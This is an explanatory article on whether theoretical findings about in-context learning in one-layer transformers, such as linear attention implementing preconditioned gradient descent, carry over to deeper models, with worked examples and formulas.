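# Do findings from one-layer transformers hold in deeper models? Minimal models of in-context learning

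## In-context learning, transformer layers and minimal models

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples or text in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers learned in training). For example, if a prompt contains three restaurant reviews, each labeled "good" or "bad", followed by an unlabeled fourth, a large language model will usually continue with the right label. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives a translation example in which the model continues "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog".

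Transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, pass their input through a stack of layers. Much of what researchers have proved about in-context learning concerns transformers with one or two layers, but the models people use have dozens. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, has 78 distinct layers and runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Raj and Reddy (2026) write in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* that mechanistic understanding of in-context learning, or knowledge of the internal steps that produce the answer, is still "restricted to shallow models and typically without feedforward blocks". The question is which findings about shallow models transfer, meaning that they also hold in deeper models.

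### What one layer does

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every later step adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers exchange information.

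A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another. The feedforward block (also called an MLP) then applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at a single token as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feedforward block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

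An attention head multiplies each token's residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. The values carry the content that the head moves between tokens. In the restaurant prompt, a head at the final position might have a query that matches the keys of the "good" and "bad" tokens. The head would then move their values to that position, where the model has to produce a label.

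Softmax attention, the standard kind, turns the dot products into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Linear attention skips this and uses the raw dot products:

$$\text{softmax:}\;\; \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

Softmax attention can single out one token from many, while linear attention, whose weights can be negative and need not add up to one, computes something closer to an average over the whole prompt. For example, if three earlier tokens have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the current query, softmax gives the first token 87% of the weight and the second 12%. Linear attention gives the first token twice as much weight as the second. Doubling all three dot products raises the first token's softmax weight to 98% but leaves the ratio under linear attention at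 two to one. Linear attention also needs less computation. As *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) explains, the sum over keys and values is the same for every query, so a model can compute it once, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. With softmax attention, it grows with the square of the length.

Softmax attention behaves like linear attention in one limit. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove that when the prompt consists of independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the output of a single softmax layer approaches a linear function of the query token as the prompt gets longer. Words in a sentence are neither independent nor Gaussian, and Boursier and Boyer note that softmax does markedly better than linear attention in practice.

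Production models also use linear attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 family, in which three layers of a linear type precede each softmax layer. The largest model it examines has 60 layers, 15 of which use softmax. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that some softmax layers are kept because a purely linear model may lose some of its ability to retrieve details from far back in the text. The linear layers in these production models contain gates and update rules that the formula above lacks, so a theorem about the formula does not automatically apply to them.

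### What more layers add

A head in the first layer computes its queries, keys and values from the tokens themselves, while a head in the second layer computes them from vectors that the first layer has changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and identify it as the key difference between one-layer and two-layer attention-only models. Without composition, a second layer would only add more heads of the same kind.

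Composition can change where a head attends, by acting on its queries and keys, or what information it moves, by acting on its values. If a first-layer head stores the identity of the preceding token in each token's representation, a second-layer head can select a token by what came before it instead of by the token's own identity. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, depend on this kind of selection.

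Feedforward blocks further expand what a deeper model can compute, because a block can apply a nonlinear function to the attention output and the next layer's attention can use the result. A stack of layers can also repeat one operation, improving an estimate a little at each layer.

### What minimal models leave out

A minimal model is a transformer with only one or two layers, often without feedforward blocks or softmax, that researchers study as a stand-in for larger ones. Many are trained on random numbers instead of natural text. Research groups differ in what they leave out, and some set-ups fall between minimal and full-sized models.

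| Set-up | Layers | Feedforward blocks | Softmax | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and Boyer | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Elhage and colleagues | up to 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Linear transformer on regression (described below) | 3 | no | no | no |
| Garg and colleagues | 12 | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-3 | 96 | yes | yes | yes |

One reason for stripping a model down is that proofs become possible. The linear transformer in the table comes from Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*. For each training prompt they draw a hidden vector $w$ of five random numbers, then 20 random inputs $x$, and compute an answer $y = w\cdot x$ for each. They write the pairs side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, with the answers in the bottom row, and add a last column that holds a new input and a zero where its answer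 should go. Each layer then computes

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \tfrac{1}{n}\,P_\ell\, Z_\ell\, M\,(Z_\ell^{\top} Q_\ell\, Z_\ell)$$

The matrix $Q$ combines the key and query matrices, $P$ serves as the value matrix, and $M$ excludes the unanswered column from the sums. The prediction is the negative of the bottom right entry after the last layer.

This formula uses only addition and multiplication, so the output of one layer is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers of the prompt. For Gaussian inputs, a mathematician can work out its average error by hand. Each further layer triples the degree, to 9 and then 27, which partly explains why so many theorems cover only one layer. With softmax, the output is no longer a polynomial, because it depends on exponentials of all the dot products.

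Ahn and colleagues chose linear attention because they wanted the simplest model that still trains the way full transformers do, and because it suits linear regression better than softmax attention does. The second reason calls for some caution, since a component chosen to fit a toy task is a weaker guide to one that engineers chose because it works on text.

Researchers also simplify transformers to make them easier to inspect. Elhage and colleagues kept softmax and real text but removed the feedforward blocks. In a one-layer model, they could then multiply the weight matrices together to see, for each head, which earlier tokens it attends to from the current token and which next tokens it then makes more likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one of the resulting tables has about 2.5 billion entries, but each entry has a plain meaning. The tables also reveal some of the model's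 mistakes. A head that raises the chance of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay", because it stores where to attend separately from what to predict.

That kind of reading gets much harder when a model includes feedforward blocks. Elhage and colleagues say they left these blocks out partly because they had much less success understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work.

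### Three things called in-context learning

Researchers use the term for three measurements, and a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

By "in-context learning", theorists mostly mean fitting a function to example pairs. Garg and colleagues draw a function $f$ at random from some class, draw random inputs, and give the model the prompt $x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}$. They say the model learns the class in context, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if its average error in predicting $f(x_{\text{query}})$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In their main experiments, the functions are linear and the inputs have 20 dimensions. They train the model only on this task, without any text.

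Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers that a language model gives on language tasks after a handful of worked examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measure it on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each, where every prompt contains ten input-output pairs and one new input. The prompts have the same shape as those in the regression experiments, but the model was trained to predict text in general and may already know the task. Prompts for French translations, for example, test partly whether the model can work out a rule from examples and partly whether it can recognise which familiar rule is wanted.

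The token-loss difference can be measured without giving the model a task. Loss is higher when a model gives lower probability to the token that came next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compare the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. They called the result the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt later suggested the name "token-loss difference", and they trace part of a dispute over induction heads to the confusion of this measure with few-shot accuracy.

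Many uses of context can improve the token-loss difference. A model that has picked up the names of a story's characters predicts page two better than page one, even though it has not learned a function from examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) would still count this as in-context learning. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, they propose that the term covers any use of context that lowers loss in a non-trivial way, including following instructions, role play and continuing time series. Most of the theory concentrates on learning from input-output pairs, which on their account is a fairly narrow part of in-context learning, so even a complete theory of regression prompts would leave the rest unexplained.

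### Function vectors

A function vector is an internal vector that summarises the task shown in a prompt and makes the model do that task when researchers insert it into a run on another prompt. To extract one for the task of giving antonyms, Todd and colleagues run the model on many prompts that list words with their opposites, and record each attention head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show any rule, and run the model again while replacing one head's output with its recorded average. If the right answer becomes much more probable, that head carries information about the task. Copying an internal value from one run into another to see its effect is called activation patching. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads (ten of them in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers). Adding it to the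 residual stream while the model reads a single word without examples makes the model more likely to give that word's opposite.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes these from task vectors, which researchers extract from the residual stream as a whole, without first selecting attention heads. Researchers first found both in large language models, and theorists are now looking for small models that reproduce something already known from large ones.

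### Five kinds of finding

Whether a finding from one-layer transformers holds in deeper models depends on whether it concerns a behaviour, an algorithm, a circuit, the course of training or a numerical law.

Garg and colleagues report that their transformer predicts linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line. This finding concerns behaviour, meaning the model's outputs, so a researcher can test whether it transfers just by giving the same prompts to a model of another depth and comparing the errors.

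An algorithm is the procedure that produces a model's outputs, and different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, a program can find the least-squares fit by inverting a matrix or by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues, cites a proof by Mahankali and colleagues that a single layer of linear attention reaches its lowest training loss on Gaussian inputs by carrying out one step of gradient descent. Other results in the same line of work are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

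A circuit is more specific still, because it consists of particular heads connected in a particular way. The usual example is the induction head, where one head copies information from the previous token into each token and a second head, in a later layer, uses that information. In large models, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because the weights are too hard to analyse directly. Two heads can both pass this test even if the circuits that produce their behaviour are different.

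Models can also be compared by the order and speed with which abilities appear during training. Olsson and colleagues describe an abrupt improvement in the token-loss difference early in the training of models with more than one layer, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Two models might end up with the same ability even if one acquired it abruptly and the other gradually.

Last, a numerical law describes how one quantity changes with another. For one family of regression tasks, Raj and Reddy derive that the error of a one-layer model without feedforward blocks falls as a power of the number of values its attention can pass from the examples to the query. A deeper model might follow a power law with a different exponent, or no power law at all. The one-layer model would have given the right form of the curve only in the first case.

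## What has been proved about one layer of linear attention

The best-known theorems about minimal models show that one layer of linear attention can fit a line to the examples in its prompt by taking one step of gradient descent. Researchers first proved that suitable weights exist, then that no other weights give a lower training loss, and then that training converges to them. The proofs rely on assumptions about the prompts, the weights and the start of training, and some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

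### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt holds $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x$, and the task is to predict the query's answer with a linear model $w\cdot x$. The usual loss is half the average squared error on the examples. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the new weights are $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

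$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x\cdot x_i)\,\eta y_i$$

This is the formula for linear attention, with $x$ as the query, $x_i$ as the keys and $\eta y_i$ as the values.

If the prompt is (1, 2), (2, 4) with the query 3, a model with a starting weight of 0 predicts 0 for both examples, so its errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input and averaging gives a gradient of (−2 − 8)/2 = −5. With a step size of 0.4, the step moves the weight from 0 to 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prediction for the query is 2 × 3 = 6.

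Attention gets the same answer without computing the weight. The dot products of the query with the two inputs are 3 and 6, and the values are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The attention sum is (3 × 0.8 + 6 × 1.6)/2 = 6.

Both examples fit the rule $y = 2x$, so 6 is also the right answer. One step gives exactly this answer because the step size, 0.4, is 1 divided by the average squared input, 2.5. The same step size would give a wrong answer if the inputs were on a different scale.

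*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the weight matrices for this construction. Each token holds an input and its answer. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the answer, while the value matrix keeps the answer and flips its sign. The layer therefore subtracts the new model's prediction from the answer entry of every token. In the example, the tokens (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0) become (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, −6), and the prediction is the last entry with its sign reversed. The first two tokens now hold the remaining errors, so another layer could take another step.

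To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on continually generated random regression tasks, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient descent step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks.

After correction for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weight matrices also matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. The trained and constructed layers also got worse in the same way on inputs from a wider range than in training. This is good evidence that the two layers use the same algorithm as well as behaving alike, although it covers only noise-free regression.

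### Preconditioning

With several input dimensions, a single step size is often not enough. If the answers are a linear function of the inputs with hidden weights $w$, one plain gradient step from zero gives roughly $\eta\Lambda w$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes their spread in each direction. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and $w$ is (1, 1). The step then gives a multiple of (4, 1), which can't equal (1, 1) for any $\eta$. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix instead of a single number. In this example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1/4 and 1 turns (4, 1) into (1, 1).

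Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that a single linear layer reaches its lowest possible training loss by taking one such step. They assume Gaussian inputs and hidden vectors, both centred on zero. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the best layer multiplies the gradient by

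$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The multiplier approaches $1/\lambda_i$ as the number of examples grows. It is smaller when the prompt has few examples, which pulls the prediction towards zero and limits the error from an unrepresentative sample. For variances of 4 and 1 and a prompt of 20 examples, the multipliers are 0.22 and 0.77, compared with 0.25 and 1 in the limit of many examples.

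These multipliers are fixed in the layer's weights, so they reflect the covariance of the training prompts rather than that of the current prompt. If the covariance never changes and the prompt is infinitely long, one good step is enough, and *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) accordingly concludes that large depth is unnecessary in this case.

The limits of one step are easy to calculate for a finite prompt. For 20-dimensional inputs with variance 1 in every direction and 40 examples without noise, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.66, and the best possible layer leaves 34% of the variance in the answers unexplained. Least squares needs only 20 examples to solve the same problem exactly. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues came close to least squares on inputs of this dimension, so it must have been doing more than the single step that is optimal for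 one linear layer.

### What training finds

A best set of weights is of little use if training gets stuck elsewhere, and the loss of even one linear layer is non-convex, meaning that its surface is not a simple bowl. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training nevertheless reaches the lowest loss. The trained layer predicts

$$\hat y = x^{\top}\,\Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

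Here $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt, $M$ is the number in the test prompt, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances. The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues found.

The proof needs all of the following:

- The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and every prompt has the same covariance.
- The hidden vectors also come from a Gaussian centred on zero, and the training answers contain no noise.
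- Each token holds an input together with its answer.
- One matrix stands in for the key and query matrices, and another for the value and output matrices.
- Training uses an unlimited supply of tasks and infinitely small steps.
- The weights start small and in a special pattern, with most entries at zero.

The initialization simplifies the problem because most of the entries that start at zero stay at zero throughout training. This leaves one matrix and one number, whose product has to reach $\Gamma^{-1}$. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the gradient cannot vanish along the way unless the loss is at its minimum, so training cannot stall before reaching it.

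If a layer is trained on prompts of $N$ examples and tested on prompts of $M$ examples, its prediction error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order $1/M + 1/N^2$, ignoring the dimension and covariance. Longer test prompts shrink only the first term. A layer trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions has a fixed multiplier of 0.66, so even with a million examples at test time, its predictions would be about two thirds of the correct size.

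### When the inputs change

The formula also implies that the trained layer approaches the best linear fit as the prompts get longer, even when the answers are noisy or follow a curve. But the layer fails if the inputs change scale. Suppose the examples in the earlier prompt become (2, 4) and (4, 8), which still follow $y = 2x$. With the old step size of 0.4, the new weight is 8, and the prediction for the query 3 is 24 instead of 6. In general, multiplying the example inputs by $c$ multiplies the layer's prediction by $c^2$ but doesn't change the least-squares prediction.

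Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that Garg and colleagues had seen the same pattern in deeper softmax transformers, which tolerated noisy answers but not rescaled inputs. So the one-layer theory correctly describes both this tolerance and this failure in a larger model.

Training a single linear layer on prompts with different covariances does not solve this problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that training still reaches the lowest loss the layer can achieve, but that loss is high because the layer uses one stored matrix for prompts that need different ones. When they draw the variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer's average prediction tends to a third of the right answer, even with unlimited examples.

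Larger models handle changes in covariance better than one layer of linear attention does. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression. A model that had seen only one covariance also handled random covariances, as long as the variances were not too large. It failed when they multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Training on varied covariances helped, although the model still fell short of least squares at a factor of 9. These models differ from one layer of linear attention in depth, softmax and feedforward blocks, so the comparison cannot show which of these helps.

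### Adding a feedforward block

The proofs so far assume that the hidden vectors average to zero. Real tasks usually have something in common, and a model that has learned the average task can make reasonable predictions without any examples. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) study this case in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* by giving the task prior (the distribution of hidden vectors) a non-zero mean $\beta^*$.

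Linear attention alone handles this badly. Its prediction multiplies the query by statistics of the examples, so it has to assemble even the default guess $\beta^*\cdot x$ out of a random sample. A feedforward block can instead compute the guess from the query token and add it to the answer entry. This does not even require a nonlinear function, and Zhang, Wu and Bartlett use a purely linear block. They prove that the best combination of attention and feedforward block takes one preconditioned gradient step from $\beta^*$ instead of from zero:

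$$\hat y = \Big(\beta^* - \Gamma_*\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\beta^*\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i\Big)\cdot x$$

The matrix $\Gamma_*$ is again a preconditioner. In the example with $y = 2x$, if the average task also has a slope of 2, the errors at the starting point are zero, so the prediction is 6 for any step size.

Without the feedforward block, the layer has an approximation error that training cannot remove. This error is at least a constant times the squared size of $\beta^*$ (weighted by the covariance of the inputs) divided by the number of examples, so the layer needs a long prompt to make up for the missing default. With the block, the lowest achievable loss does not depend on $\beta^*$, and it is within a constant factor of the best that any method could achieve, provided the signal is not too strong compared with the noise.

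Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also tested the idea on six-layer GPT-2 models with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. When the hidden vectors averaged to zero, the loss was 0.003 with feedforward blocks and 0.024 without them. When every entry of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with the blocks and 8.871 without them. The theorem covers only one linear layer, but the need for feedforward blocks evidently persists in a deeper softmax model. This result is also a reason to distrust conclusions from attention-only models about tasks with a shared component.

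Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that training converges when it adjusts $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ directly. They do not prove this for training that adjusts the block's actual weight matrices, where the loss is more complicated.

### A prompt as a change to feedforward weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a different connection between attention and feedforward blocks. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query token when the model reads the query alone, and $a'$ the output when it also reads the prompt. The feedforward block begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$. Removing the prompt and changing $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ has the same effect as keeping the prompt if $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

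$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $a$ confirms this, because $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a'-a)$, the difference that the prompt makes. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix, $a$ is (1, 0) and $a'$ is (1, 2), then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. $\Delta W$ is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. If it is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, 2,000 numbers therefore determine all million of its entries.

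The identity requires only that $a$ is not zero. It holds with softmax, and a version that also changes the bias vectors holds for any number of layers with residual connections. Dherin and colleagues checked that version in a ten-layer transformer, where the outputs with the prompt and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

This result is so general that it doesn't explain much about learning. It holds for random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task, and when a recurrent network replaces attention. Something else must explain why the change improves a trained transformer's answers.

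The change also depends on the query, because $a$ does, so each query has its own $\Delta W$. Fitting a line to data, by contrast, gives one line that can be used for every new input. In a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues could approximate these changes with a single fixed change fitted to up to 100 queries, and the approximation improved as they added queries.

Dherin and colleagues also write the change from each added prompt token as a step of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way if the loss may change at every step. To get gradient descent on the ordinary squared error, they need linear attention and specially chosen weights, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

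Their experiments give some support to a stronger reading. They compared the implicit changes with ordinary training of the feedforward weights on the same linear regression examples. Both reduced the test loss in similar ways, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. These results are for models trained on regression, and the identity does not guarantee the same similarity elsewhere.

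### One layer of softmax attention

Softmax complicates the gradient descent construction. For small dot products $z$, the exponential $e^z$ is about $1 + z$. The $z$ term gives linear attention, but the 1 adds a plain average of all the values to the output. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match one gradient step and suggested that this offset is the reason. A second head can approximately cancel the offset by subtraction.

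In long Gaussian prompts the offset disappears by itself, because the values average out to zero. Boursier and Boyer show that softmax attention becomes linear in this same limit. They also prove that the gradients converge and that the approximation holds throughout training, so the convergence result of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett carries over to one softmax layer if the prompts are long enough. It is unclear how long the prompts must be. The error bound falls as a power of the prompt length, but the exponent depends on the dimension and the weights, so the bound could fall slowly.

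Softmax also lets one layer learn algorithms unrelated to fitting a line, such as the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a query the label of the closest example. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) place all inputs on a sphere, where the closest example also has the largest dot product with the query. The layer then only has to learn to multiply the dot products by a large number. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives the closest example 42% of the weight, but multiplying them by 50 first raises its share to more than 99%.

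Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution and drives the training loss to zero, even though the loss is non-convex. They freeze the value matrix, merge the key and query matrices, and draw the training inputs uniformly from the sphere, with random labels. All weights start at zero except one, which keeps the query from attending to its own blank label. With this initialization, two numbers are enough to describe the whole course of training.

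The trained layer also still implements the rule on new distributions, as long as the inputs stay on the sphere, the labels are bounded, and examples with different labels are rarely at nearly the same distance from the query. This guarantee is broader than the one for linear attention, whose predictions go wrong when the covariance changes. The algorithm that a one-layer transformer runs in context therefore depends on the training task and the type of attention, and is not always gradient descent.

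### Which assumptions matter

Merging the key and query matrices is mostly a convenience, because only their product affects the output. Merging could still change training, but *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* reports that training linear attention with separate matrices matches its theory after a change of variables. Theorists still use this simplification. For example, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges the two matrices, removes softmax and fixes the value matrix to the identity.

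The assumption of Gaussian inputs is also mostly for convenience. The exact preconditioner depends on it, but von Oswald and colleagues used uniformly distributed inputs and still found that the layer performs one step of gradient descent. Removing softmax is harmless for long prompts with Gaussian inputs, but a layer without softmax could not implement the nearest-neighbour solution.

The convergence proofs of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett and of Li and colleagues both depend on special starting weights, and both groups leave other starting points to future work. The requirement may be less strict in practice, because the layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained from small weights reached the expected solution.

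Some assumptions are necessary for the layer to succeed. If the covariance is not fixed, training still converges, but the resulting layer gives wrong answers. If the hidden vectors do not average to zero, attention needs a feedforward block. The construction also requires each input and its answer to be in the same token. Text does not arrive that way, and when the two are in separate tokens, an extra layer has to bring them together.

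The single layer is the hardest assumption to remove from the training proofs. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), which also considers several layers, cites only two earlier studies of how multilayer softmax attention trains. Both train the layers one at a time, whereas in a real model all the layers change together.

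## Theory of when extra layers change the solution

A second layer of linear attention can take another gradient step on the errors that the first layer left. When prompts are long and all have the same covariance, a single preconditioned step leaves almost no error to correct. Theorists have found that extra layers change the solution if the prompt is short, if the input covariance differs between prompts, or if early layers can narrow down the possibilities that later layers have to distinguish.

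### A solvable model with many layers

In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan work out the first two cases. Their model is a stack of $L$ linear attention layers without feedforward blocks. It fits a hidden vector $w$ to $P$ examples with $D$-dimensional inputs. They merge the weight matrices of a layer into one matrix $\Gamma$, which all the layers share, so that each layer takes one preconditioned gradient step. If the answers contain no noise, the part of $w$ that the model is still missing after $L$ layers is

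$$\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{L}\,\Gamma\hat\Sigma\Big)^{L} w$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in the current prompt. In one dimension the bracket is a number, and each layer multiplies the remaining error by it. If the number is 0.5, ten layers leave about 0.1% of the error.

The formula gives the error for one prompt. To get the average error, Bordelon and colleagues let the number of examples $P$ and the number of dimensions $D$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\alpha = P/D$. The random differences between prompts then average out, which makes exact results possible. They do this for inputs with equal variance in every direction, inputs with unequal variances that stay fixed, and inputs whose covariance rotates from prompt to prompt.

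### Equal variances and short prompts

Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and the hidden vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. By symmetry, training then makes $\Gamma$ a multiple $\gamma$ of the identity matrix. The error of a single layer, as a share of the variance in the answers, is the average of $(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $\hat\Sigma$. These eigenvalues are the variances of the prompt's inputs along their principal axes.

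The true variances are all 1, but those in a finite sample scatter around 1. Their mean is 1 and their mean square is $1 + 1/\alpha$, so the error is

$$1 - 2\gamma + \gamma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The error is smallest at $\gamma = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, where it equals $1/(1+\alpha)$. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, $\alpha$ is 2 and the error is 33%, close to the 34% from the exact one-layer formula.

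A model with unlimited depth can run gradient descent until it converges. It then recovers $w$ exactly in every direction that the examples cover. Since $P$ examples cover at most $P$ of the $D$ directions, the remaining error is $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$. For depths in between, one can average $(1-\gamma\lambda/L)^{2L}$ over the same eigenvalues and choose the best $\gamma$:

| Examples per dimension ($\alpha$) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | Unlimited layers |
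|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 7% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Depth makes the largest difference when there are about as many examples as dimensions ($\alpha \approx 1$). With fewer examples, much of the error comes from missing information, which more layers can't supply. With many more, the error of one layer is already small, and it goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha = 1$, ten layers are still far from the limit because the sample has almost no variance in some directions, and gradient descent makes slow progress along them.

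An appendix by Bordelon and colleagues has a one-layer formula that reduces to $1/(1+\alpha)^2$ without noise. This is the squared distance between the trained multiplier and 1, which would be the error on an infinitely long test prompt. On prompts of the training length, the error should be $1/(1+\alpha)$, as derived above. At $\alpha = 1$, the first formula gives 25% and the second gives 50%.

Noise in the answers makes large steps less useful, because larger steps also fit more of the noise. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$ times the variance of the noise-free answers, the best multiplier for one layer falls to $\alpha/(\alpha+1+\sigma^2)$ and the error rises to $(1+\sigma^2)/(\alpha+1+\sigma^2)$. With four examples per dimension and as much noise as signal, the error is 33%, compared with 20% without noise.

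### One covariance for every prompt

If the variances differ between directions but every prompt has the same covariance $\Sigma$, the trained weights can store a separate multiplier for each direction. Bordelon and colleagues show that $\Gamma$ approaches $L\,\Sigma^{-1}$. In a long prompt $\hat\Sigma$ equals $\Sigma$, so the bracket in the error formula is zero. The first layer then removes the whole error, so a one-layer model does as well as a deeper one.

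They call this solution brittle because it depends on the covariance staying the same. If the test prompts have a covariance $\Sigma'$ instead, the fully trained model leaves

$$\big(I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'\big)^{L} w$$

If the variance along one axis has risen by a factor $s$, each layer multiplies the error along that axis by $1-s$. Extra layers therefore shrink the error when $s < 2$ and increase it when $s > 2$. At $s = 2$, the error keeps its size and only changes sign. For $s = 1.5$, one layer leaves half of the error and ten layers leave 0.1%. For $s = 4$, which corresponds to doubling the inputs, each layer multiplies the error by −3, so two layers make it nine times as large.

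The GPT-2-style transformers that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett tested also handled moderate changes in variance but not large ones, although they may use a different algorithm.

### A covariance that changes between prompts

A model trained on several covariances cannot store one multiplier that suits them all. Suppose the true weight is 2, prompt A has inputs 1 and 2, and prompt B has inputs 2 and 4. Their average squared inputs are 2.5 and 10, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-2.5\eta$ in A and by $1-10\eta$ in B.

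As in the earlier example of rescaled inputs, a single step of 0.4 from a weight of zero is exact for A but takes the weight to 8 for B. A single step of 0.1 is exact for B but leaves 75% of A's error. The best single step for both is 0.16, which leaves 60% of the error in each prompt, with opposite signs. But ten steps of 0.1 leave only $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of A's error and none of B's, because the first step already solves B.

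Adding more examples to prompts A and B would not help the single step. If the new inputs have the same average square as the existing ones, the averages stay at 2.5 and 10, and the conflict between them remains. Depth can therefore still be useful for very long prompts.

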